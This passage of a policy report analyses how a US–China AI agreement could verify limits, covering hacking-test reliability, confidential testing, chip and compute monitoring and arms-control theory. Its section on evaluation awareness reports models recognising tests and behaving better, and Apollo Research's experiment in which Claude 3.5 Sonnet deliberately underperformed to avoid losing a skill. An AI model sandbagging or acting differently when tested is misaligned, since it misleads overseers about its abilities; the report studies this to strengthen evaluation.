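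Hacking tests have become outdated as quickly. In scores CAISI published in July 2026, the best model reached 57.2% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser software. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, had scored 78.5% and that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September. Those two figures are OpenAI's, and it may have run the test differently from CAISI. Even so, a test that could distinguish between the strongest models in early summer could no longer do so by autumn.

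A limit can still be right when models score far above it. If the parties chose 50% because a model at that level could do serious damage, a model that scores 100% gives them more reason to keep the limit. The limit becomes outdated when the tasks no longer represent the danger, for instance because software companies have fixed the flaws and most users have installed the fixes. It also becomes less useful if the parties want to distinguish a dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one, since both now score 100%. And governments may be unwilling to keep a limit that nearly every new model exceeds, even if the original reason for it still applies.

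The token budget used in testing also affects how soon governments expect models to reach a limit. UK AISI found that progress in hacking over the past year looked about 60% faster when it tested models with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An official who relied on the smaller budget would expect models to take longer to reach the limit, and might see less need to negotiate now.

Models can change without getting a new name. UK AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. A rule that required a test only when a company announced a new model would not have covered this version.

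Leaked test questions are another source of error. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, wrote roughly a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this. An 8-point effect could move the invented model from 46% to 54%. Leaked questions might also explain part of the gap between DeepSeek's own scores for V4 Pro and CAISI's, but the private tasks in CAISI's suite may simply have been harder.

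ARC Prize tries to prevent the problem by reporting top scores only on tasks it keeps wholly or partly private (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). This makes the scores more trustworthy, but secrecy could not keep ARC-AGI-3 from becoming outdated, because models got better at the games or had better tools for playing them.

### Evaluation awareness and underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and it may change how the model behaves. Testers can't observe it directly, but some models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its September 2025 account of the model's tests, reports such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated behaviour tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with these remarks, the model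 misbehaved somewhat more often. It may therefore have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests.

Models' ability to recognise tests is most damaging for tests of loss of control, which are supposed to show what a model does when nobody is checking. A hacking test is less vulnerable, since recognising a test doesn't help a model break into a computer. But a model can still perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 the British organisation Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when it had reason to do well. Apollo Research designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that sandbagging is possible but not how often it happens.

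Sandbagging remains a concern with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users to watch for it in GPT-6.2 Astra. His warning concerns everyday work and is based on impressions rather than a controlled comparison, but testers would also find it hard to distinguish sandbagging from lack of skill.

Because models can underperform, passing a hacking test is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that solves a fresh, secret task has the ability to do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, may have been given too little time, or may have held back. Tests therefore provide much better evidence that a model is above a limit than that it is below one, but a government deciding whether to allow a release mainly needs evidence that the model is below the limit.

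Governments with a stake in the result make this worse. A government that wants its leading company to release a model has little reason to look hard for hidden skill. Its laboratory could obtain a low score by using ordinary tools and a modest budget, without anyone giving a dishonest order. When the same government tests a rival's model, it has the opposite incentive. The US Air Force panel of 1977 similarly chose too small a correction for Soviet test yields because it cared more about one kind of error.

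Further training a model on similar tasks often reveals an ability that earlier tests missed. The other government can't try this before release because only the developer has the weights. It would see a score of 46% and have to guess whether the model was weak, the test was weak, or the model deliberately underperformed.

### Whether a score predicts harm

Seismologists could estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic signal because they had signals from explosions of known size to compare it with. AI testers have no similar data linking a model's score on hacking tests to the damage it would cause. They would need models with known scores, records of what criminals did with each one, and some way to separate the model's contribution from the criminals' own skill. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

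Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that a model scores below a limit, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic. They think many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even with secure equipment and proof that testers have the right model, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage. They wrote before most of the measurements described here, but the newer work has revealed more about errors in test scores than about how the scores relate to harm.

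A pass rate is a poor measure of what an attacker gains from a model. The AI security company Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If one attempt costs $10, about what UK AISI paid on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, a model with a 50% pass rate costs $20 per success and one with a 5% pass rate costs $200. A criminal who expects to extort a million dollars from a hospital would pay either amount, although repeated failures might alert the hospital's staff. The clause would restrict a model that scored slightly above 50% but not the one that scored 5%.

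A model's average score may matter less than which tasks it can solve. One model might solve 60% of the tasks because most are easy, while another solves only 20% but can find an unknown flaw in widely used software. A limit on the average score would restrict the first model and allow the second, more dangerous one. The parties could reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for the few tasks closest to the threat they fear.

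Those tasks tend to be long and expensive, so testers have few of them. Six successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Hundreds of short puzzles give a much more precise score, but they are less like a real attack. Even the simulated network, if nobody is watching it for intruders, may be easier to attack than a real one.

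Tests of knowledge measure danger even less directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will lead testers to misjudge real risks, and considers it a priority to check this for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The prediction is based on tests of other properties, so it is a reason to be cautious about biological limits but does not show that tests of biological knowledge misjudge risk.

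Real events give hacking tests a little support. Willison found GPT-6 Astra's high scores unsurprising after the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face that Bessent had mentioned. Models that do well in tests can evidently do damage outside them. But a single incident can't show whether a limit of 50% is more sensible than one of 30% or 80%.

### The error that the 150-kiloton limit tolerated

Nuclear negotiators also accepted large measurement errors. The table compares these with errors in AI testing, expressing each as the factor by which a measurement might be wrong. For pass rates, the factor applies to the odds (successes per failure), as in CAISI's ratings. A 46% pass rate means odds of 46 to 54, or 0.85, and a 58% pass rate means odds of 1.38, which is 1.6 times as high.

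| Source of error | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Yield estimated from distant stations, 1980s | A 150-kiloton test appears as 75 to 300 | 2 |
| Yield measured with a cable beside the bomb | A 150-kiloton test appears as 115 to 195 | 1.3 |
| Wrong constants for the test site | A 150-kiloton test appears as 465 | 3.1 |
| Sampling error with 200 tasks (invented) | 46% could be 39% to 53% | 1.3 |
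| Ten times the computing budget (invented) | 46% becomes 58% | 1.6 |
| Twenty times the computing budget (UK AISI) | A 2-hour time horizon becomes 14 hours | 7 |

The comparison is rough because kilotons, odds and hours measure different things, but it suggests that sampling error is not the main obstacle. Under a common protocol, a model with a true pass rate of 57% would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of scoring 50% or less on 200 tasks. A Soviet test of 300 kilotons, twice the limit, had a slightly smaller chance of appearing legal.

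Differences in set-up are more like wrong constants in a formula, because they push every result in the same direction and can be larger than the random error. The correction for the Semipalatinsk test site stayed valid because the rock there did not change. Two laboratories could calibrate their hacking tests on the same open model, but they would have to repeat the work every few months as new tools and models came out.

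Would-be cheats also faced more uncertainty under the nuclear limit because they could not predict the seismic estimate. An AI developer can try similar tasks privately and get a good idea of its score before the official test.

### Designing a limit around the error

Testers can address most of these faults, though nearly every remedy has a drawback. Fresh secret tasks would reduce the effect of leaked questions and make it harder for a developer to prepare. But no two sets of tasks are equally difficult, so the same score limit would represent a different level of ability on each set. The laboratories could adjust the limit by running an older reference model on both sets. Suppose that model scored 40% on the old tasks and 30% on the new ones. Its odds of success would be 0.67 on the old set and 0.43 on the new one, which is 0.64 times as high. If other models' odds fell by the same proportion,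 a limit of 50% on the old set would correspond to about 39% on the new one. That assumption is doubtful when the new tasks require different skills, and a government whose company had just failed the test would probably dispute it.

If the US and Chinese governments each write half of the secret tasks, each country's developers might learn about the half their own government wrote. A third country could write them all instead, but the United States and China would then have to accept a limit based on tasks that neither has seen.

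Testers use worst-case elicitation to avoid scores that are too low. They try to match the effort of the most capable attacker the clause is meant to stop. Some developers already promise this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that plans to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it has in mind, but notes that the company could say more about what resources it assumes they have. An agreement would need to state those resources in figures, such as 50 million tokens per attempt.

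The computing would be affordable. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $10,000. Skilled engineers would cost more, and their methods could be sensitive, since a good way to bring out a model's hacking ability would also help attackers. Because better tools could make a model more capable after its release, the parties could set the limit well below the level that worries them.

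McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several token budgets instead of one. For a treaty, both laboratories might test a model with 5, 15 and 50 million tokens and report all three results. If the score had levelled off by 50 million, the governments could be fairly confident in it. If it was still rising, they would know the figure was a minimum. UK AISI is working on ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones, but a government would be wise not to accept a prohibition based on a forecast.

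Scheduled revision would help keep the tests from becoming outdated. A yearly review would have been too slow for ARC-AGI-3, and probably for ExploitBench, so the parties might also agree to replace a test whenever three models score above 80%. They would have to decide in advance what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. Either side can end the limit by refusing to cooperate if the old test lapses, but if it stays in force, the side that prefers it has no reason to negotiate.

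The parties could also use a band instead of a single threshold. For example, a model scoring below 40% could go ahead, one scoring above 60% would need the agreed safeguards, and a score in between would lead to further work. The ten points on each side of 50% cover the sampling error of about 7 points and leave 3 for small differences between laboratories. In the invented example, the American score of 46% and the Chinese score of 58% both fall inside the band, so the laboratories would look for the cause of the gap, and soon find the difference in budgets, rather than announce opposite verdicts.

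A model with a true pass rate of 50% would score above 60% only about once in 400 tests. But a model with a true rate of 60%, at the band's upper edge, would still score above and below that edge about equally often. The band makes disputes over such results less serious, because each edge separates further testing from one definite outcome, rather than full permission from a ban. It would not be wide enough for errors as large as those on ARC-AGI-3, so it can supplement a common protocol but not replace one.

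Inside the band, the clause could require consultation. An invented version might read:

> If a model scores between 40% and 60% on the current test, its developer's government shall notify the other government and delay the release of the weights for 30 days. During that time the two governments' laboratories shall compare their methods and repeat the test where they disagree.

Governments could tolerate larger errors under this rule because a mistaken score would delay a company's model by a month rather than block its publication. They would also respond to a high score by asking questions before making accusations, an approach that might have spared the two nuclear powers much of their quarrel over yields. The American order of June 2026 already works somewhat like this domestically, since a model that exceeds its threshold becomes a candidate for review.

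Current tests could probably support a clause of this kind if both countries used the same protocol and kept it up to date. They are not good enough to support an automatic ban at 50%. Premise 4 therefore holds for a modest limit but not for the strict one the argument began with.

Consultation is a weak safeguard against the release of weights, because if the 30 days end without agreement, the developer can publish the model and neither government can take it back. Officials might also receive more cases than they can handle. ARC Prize's results list 21 entries for new models between 1 September and 20 November 2026, nearly two a week. Most would not be both open and strong enough to fall under the clause, but if the lower edge of the band were out of date, consultations could become so routine that senior officials stopped attending.

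## What an agreement would have to verify besides test results

Suppose the two governments have agreed on a hacking test and adopted the invented clause, with its band from 40% to 60%. A laboratory in one country reports that a company's new model scored 38%, so the company may publish the weights. The other government could think the test excellent and still doubt the report, because a score leaves four questions open:

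- Is the model that the laboratory tested the one the company will publish or use?
- Does the country have other models that nobody has declared?
- Did anyone alter the model after the test?
- Did the laboratory run the test as agreed?

How much each question matters depends on what the agreement limits. The invented clause restricts only publication, so a secret model that never leaves a company's computers would not break it. Publication also makes a swapped or altered model easy to spot. If the laboratory announces the digital fingerprint of the file it tested, anyone who downloads the published weights can compute their fingerprint and compare the two. The company would have to register every version it publishes, because even harmless rounding of the weights changes the fingerprint. This check would make cheating hard to deny, though it comes too late to stop the release.

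When a model is private, outsiders have no file to compare. If an agreement limited what countries may develop, undeclared models would become the main worry.

### A confidential test, step by step

An American company would hardly give its private weights to Chinese testers, and the testers would not want to show the company their secret tasks. A confidential test puts the weights and the tasks into a protected computer that neither side can look inside. Baker and colleagues describe the hardware feature this relies on, known as Confidential Computing, and Scher and Thiergart explain how to use it for evaluations. For the hacking test, the procedure might go like this:

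1. The company computes a fingerprint of the weights and of the software that runs them, and gives it to the testers. This commits the company to one version of the model without revealing it.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test. It fixes the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and it limits what may leave the computer.
3. The company sends its weights and the testers send their tasks, both encrypted. The computer unlocks them only for the program that both sides have approved.
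4. The computer checks the weights against the fingerprint, then runs and scores the test.
5. Only the score comes out. The computer signs it with a secret key built into the chip, which ties the score to that model and that program.
6. When the company puts the model into service, the chips there produce a signed fingerprint too, and the testers check that it matches.

The signed statement is an attestation, technical proof that a stated computation ran on a stated model or chip, without revealing the rest. It can show that the laboratory followed every rule written into the program. Comparing fingerprints later can expose a swapped or altered model, but the procedure would not reveal a second model that the company never mentioned.

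If the program releases only the score, the company's secrets are fairly safe. A count of successes between 0 and 200 carries less than 8 bits of information, far too little to leak a model. But the testers also learn very little. In the international network's first exercise, the laboratories found the source of a six-point gap by exchanging code and logs, which they could not have done with the score alone. The program could also release the number of crashes and time-outs, though this would reveal slightly more.

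Requiring an exact match of fingerprints may be too strict for a private model. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. They suggest a secure record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The governments would then have to define what counts as a slight difference, because a short round of extra training on hacking tasks might leave most weights nearly unchanged and still raise the score considerably.

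Tests of agents are harder to run inside the protected computer. The machines that the model attacks would have to be inside it too, since a connection to the outside could leak the tasks or the weights. Worst-case elicitation may also require testers to retrain the model, and a program written in advance can't easily replace a skilled engineer who tries one idea after another. Scher and Thiergart mention an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries build and trust to do this work and report only the result. Both governments would first have to be convinced that it was competent and had no hidden loyalties.

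Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. A pilot among friendly partners can show that the procedure works, but not that it would withstand a government determined to cheat. According to Scher and Thiergart, in 2024 confidential computing on Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked only on one chip at a time, whereas large models run on many. Nvidia also had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks, which matters because a government that hosts the computer can take it apart.

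The security record of similar hardware gives some reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Each government would also have to trust the chip's maker, but Chinese officials might suspect a back door in an Nvidia chip, and American officials would surely suspect one in a Huawei chip.

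### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart organise their study around three policy goals: finding out where another country's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether model evaluations are authentic. Inspectors with enough access could check all three now, and secure technology might later do so with less intrusion. The waiting times in the table are their 2024 estimates.

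| Goal | With inspectors | With better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras | Chips prove their own location (2 to 4 years) |
| Rule out a large training run | Read the code, or restrict the links between groups of chips | Secure devices beside the chips check their work (2 to 5 years) |
| Authenticate an evaluation | Watch the developer's staff run the test | Confidential test with matching fingerprints (1 to 4 years) |

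A server whose position both sides know can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away by cable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this method for enforcing American export controls and classes it as non-invasive. It also presents export enforcement as a chance to try out tools that a later international agreement could use. That may make China less willing to accept the tools, since American officials would be using them to keep chips out of China.

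Restricting the links between chips is perhaps the most useful measure available now. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. To train a model with a trillion weights, the groups would have to exchange a correction for every weight after each training step, which comes to 2 terabytes at two bytes per correction. Over a link of 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. The same link could carry over a million words of text a second, enough to serve many users.

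Inspectors could check this arrangement by examining the cables and watching the cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could set it up within a year using existing technology. It would hinder permitted work that moves more data, such as generating video. New training methods that exchange corrections less often, or compress them, could make the limit ineffective.

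### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks that closely match the four questions. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies trained and used their declared models as they said, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A country that wants to cheat will do so where inspection is weakest, so doing the other three tasks well would not protect the agreement.

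They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The most revealing would be security features inside the AI chips. A chip would start only with approved system software and keep a signed record of the models, code and data it used. Some chips have basic versions of these features, but probably not versions that could resist a state. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Designers could also make chips block forbidden work, which would deal with hidden data centres too, but it would give somebody the power to disable another country's computers.

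Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and inspectors compare the sample with the work the company declared. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, and both countries could examine the taps, which are much simpler than AI chips. But researchers still have to show that they can tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work.

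Work published in 2026 aims to reduce the trust that taps require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic as evidence for later checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with a closed auditing environment that restricts what inspectors can take away. The design's security depends on repeating calculations on separate equipment and comparing the answers. In an online discussion of the design, titled *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader objected that training is harder to check by repetition than text generation, because each step depends on the ones before it. Companies could save copies of a model during training so that inspectors can start partway through, but they would have to store and protect a great deal of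 sensitive data.

The same reader pointed out that false alarms could help a country cheat. If the system often flags innocent work, a country could keep its violations small enough to look like the usual errors, and inspectors might learn to ignore the alarms.

Analogue sensors, such as power meters, would reveal less than taps, and inspectors would use them to check how much of the chips' computing time the declared work explains. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors would re-run random parts of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the power readings with what that work should need. If they could account for 95% of the total, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours would equal 500 chips running all month. That might be too little to train a leading model, but someone could use about 3% of it to retrain an existing model on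 64 chips for a week.

A training run can also use more computation than expected for legitimate reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory may take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. A company could hide forbidden work in a difference that large. Researchers still need better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tests that can detect code written to fool the check.

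The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a safe way to report violations, with protections such as asylum. Inspectors could interview engineers and compare their accounts for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking, as they no doubt already do. Baker and colleagues consider these layers the closest to ready, because they need little new technology and have precedents in other fields. Their effectiveness is uncertain, because a secret project with a few loyal staff could avoid exposure by whistleblowers or interviews, and a government that relies on intelligence may be unable to show its evidence to others.

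Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so if the United States and China signed an agreement soon, they would depend mainly on inspectors, employees and spies. The layers were also designed for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months. Retraining a tested model on 64 chips is a far smaller job, so a private model altered after its test could go unnoticed. Chip features and network taps might eventually detect changes of that size, but power meters and interviews probably would not.

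Hidden data centres may be the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that sites equivalent to about 10,000 H100s or more remain mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. With active concealment, it can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The production of new chips is easier to track because few factories can make them.

### Limiting computation instead

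The strongest objection to premise 1 is that governments could base a first agreement on computation and leave hacking scores out of it, because large data centres are still much easier to see than a model's hacking skill. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers of the most advanced models need it. Daley adds that a large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it can produce evidence before the model is finished. A hacking test can begin only once there is a model to test.

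The objection is correct about verifying compliance. An inspector checking whether a company used more than 10^26 operations does not need to know how well the model hacks. The two countries could also negotiate the figure, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

But the figure would not keep its meaning for long. Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation. If training efficiency triples each year, which is an assumption for this example and not a measured rate, the number of operations needed after t years is

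C(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

After two years, a training run that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^25. A company that stayed at the old limit could by then train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 operations when the governments signed. The same progress makes hidden data centres more dangerous. The last two columns of the table assume that each hidden chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

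| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 hidden chips | Time on 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 days | 1 day |

Somebody therefore has to revise the limit, and shared tests would help. To measure efficiency, researchers compare how much computation different models needed to reach the same score. Suppose American tests show that efficiency has tripled each year while Chinese tests show it has only doubled. After two years, the Americans would want to lower the limit to 1.1 × 10^25 and the Chinese to 2.5 × 10^25. Each government might suspect the other of choosing tests that suited its own companies.

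The governments could avoid this quarrel by agreeing in advance to divide the limit by three every year. Inspectors could enforce that schedule without testing any models. But the limit would let through models it was meant to prevent if progress was faster than expected, and block harmless ones if it was slower. Shared tests would help the governments set a more sensible limit.

A lower limit also covers more data centres, including smaller ones unrelated to advanced AI. Inspectors could not safely ignore these, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart wanted to exempt as many small sites as possible to keep the burden tolerable, but they doubted that exempting sites with a few thousand chips would remain safe.

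A limit on training would miss some abilities entirely. The best models could complete much longer hacking tasks when British testers gave them 20 times as many tokens, without any further training. Daley notes the same weakness and treats training computation as an early warning sign that governments can use for now and should replace as the technology changes. An agreement could also limit how people use finished models, but inspectors would then have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep a model's weights in a few guarded data centres. That is impossible once a company has published the weights, so a limit on computation would do little about the danger that the invented clause addresses.

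### A pause on training: "Plan A"

The most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement built on computation is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which both countries would first declare their computing facilities. They would then pause all new training, probably by having inspectors confirm that chips run only existing models. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, dates these two steps in the scenario to 2029 at the latest. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules, and companies would have to publish their algorithms.

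Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains its later stages. Each country could send auditors to the other's licensed data centres. A cap on model capabilities would rise at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and spend about ten years using models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

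Verifying the pause would require almost no capability testing. Inspectors could use restricted links, network taps and site visits to check that chips were running models for users rather than training new ones. The governments might still want test results to decide whether the danger justified a pause and, later, whether to end it.

The moving ceiling, by contrast, is a capability threshold, so both governments would have to agree on how capable the newest models were before each increase. If American and Chinese laboratories' results differed by 12 points, as in the earlier hypothetical example, one country's models could be banned while equally capable models remained legal in the other. The tests would also have to stay useful for years as models approached the level of the best human experts, but in 2026 developers exhausted some hard tests within months.

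*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, relies on tests even to adjust its rules about computation. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The government would measure the ability of unreleased models and change those shares if progress was too fast. The group recommends keeping some tests private and training models further to reveal any that deliberately underperform. It expects that an international version would need to give auditors more access, and that the United States and China would find it hard to agree on who the auditors should be. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time because nobody could check how they were being used.

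The scenario's verification depends heavily on finding the chips. By the scenario's estimate, the two governments could locate 98.5% of them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, give a figure of about 99% for the share in large data centres that countries could declare, and put the initial cost of the verification hardware below $10 billion. If a country had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, however, the missing 1.5% would be 75,000, enough at the speed assumed above to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

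According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because it could not keep up with the much larger open projects. That is less reassuring during a pause, when the open projects are not advancing. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and disagreement among the group's members.

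Two other criticisms concern how quickly a violation could become dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that chips and forbidden algorithms would pile up while the agreement held. Since companies would have to publish their discoveries, a country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once. In the scenario's online discussion, a reader of the AI Futures Project objected that limits on giant data centres would not stop someone who discovered an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. In either case, periodic capability tests would give little warning, because a model could improve a great deal between tests.

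China might also refuse. Kimmel thinks Beijing could see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain China's rise, and doubts that China, while behind, would offer the openness and restraint that arms control requires.

### Which agreements need shared tests

The need for shared tests therefore varies a good deal between agreements:

| Agreement | Need for shared capability tests | Hardest thing to verify |
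|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | Little | That there are no hidden data centres |
| Limit on training computation | Little for checking, more at each revision | That scattered sites are not working together |
| Pause on training | Little for checking, a lot for deciding when to start or end it | That chips serving users are not also training |
| Ban on publishing weights above a score | Essential | That a low score is genuine, before release |
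| Ceiling on the ability of all models | Essential | That nobody has an undeclared or retrained model |

Premise 1 is only that an agreement will contain a term somebody has to measure, as every agreement in the table does. The case for comparing hacking tests depends on a narrower premise, that the term is an ability. The invented clause fits that premise, but the first agreement the two countries sign may not. If it limited computation instead, the parties would still need a common method of measurement. They would have to decide, for instance, whether repeated calculations count, and whether an operation on heavily rounded numbers counts as much as one on precise numbers.

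According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Measuring a model's hacking ability or the computation used to train it would do little to verify that, because neither measurement shows whether an officer approved a strike. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

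Harack also finds that research done now could make later agreements more likely by lowering the cost of verification and easing security worries. If the two governments expect to limit computation first, they could prepare most directly by agreeing on how to count operations and trying out a network tap on a small cluster that both can inspect. Comparing hacking tests would prepare them better for a limit on publishing model weights, and for the first revision of a limit on computation.

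## What joint work costs, and whether governments would use it

To develop a hacking test or a way of counting operations together, each government would have to show its rival some of how its experts work. Premise 5 is that each side would gain more from the joint work than it gave up, and premise 6 is that governments would use the results in time. Research on arms control gives reasons to doubt both premises.

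### Access that reassures and exposes

Two rivals in an arms race could both save money by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because such access reveals more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country could remove that fear by giving inspectors full access.

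In their model, one country may secretly build weapons while another watches it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case the cheat gains G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watching country detects it with probability τ. Success or detection ends the agreement, and the cheat loses its reward for complying. That reward can't exceed S, the total that the two countries save by avoiding an arms race. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the country can be induced to comply if

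[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the country can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. The condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 7, so the watching country needs at least a 63% chance of detecting an attempt.

Giving inspectors more access raises the chance of detection but also reveals more secrets. Beyond some point, the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at an 80% chance of detection, any access that gives a chance between 63% and 80% suits both countries. If it comes at 50%, no agreement is possible, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

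A larger gain from cheating raises the required chance of detection, which reaches 88% if G is 50 instead of 40. This is a particular problem for AI because some people expect a modest lead to become permanent. Daley accepts that if they are right, the leading country would have little reason to join even a system of mutual warning.

Inspections can expose weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. British officials feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. An AI laboratory could have a similar reason to avoid a joint test if it suspected that the other side's testers would find model abilities that its own testers had missed.

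These costs arise mainly when one country inspects what the other keeps private. Two laboratories that compare methods on a published model reveal little private information, since both already have the weights. Visiting experts could spy on their hosts, but the laboratories could avoid visits by exchanging files and meeting in a third country.

Technical design can also reduce the security risk of later inspections. In the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. It devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty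 depended on both changes, because each side had to be satisfied that inspections would not endanger its security.

Another suggestion is to use a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself. If Singapore held the secret hacking tasks, for example, each government would want to know who else could read them.

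### A technology that is hard to separate from everything else

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Daley takes two reasons for this from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

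Inspectors can cope with one of these problems more easily than with both. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But such plants have few other uses, and a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Space technology has both problems. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. The talks produced no ban.

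AI has both problems too. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief, and one data centre may serve online shops, researchers and an intelligence agency. By this reasoning, advanced models are among the worst candidates for a limit on what countries may possess.

The invented clause partly avoids the difficulty because it limits an act, publishing a model's weights, that anyone can see whatever the model is for. But outsiders may learn of a violation only after the damage is done. Premise 5 still looks stronger for a rule about releases than for a ceiling on private models, because checking a ceiling would require continual access to those models.

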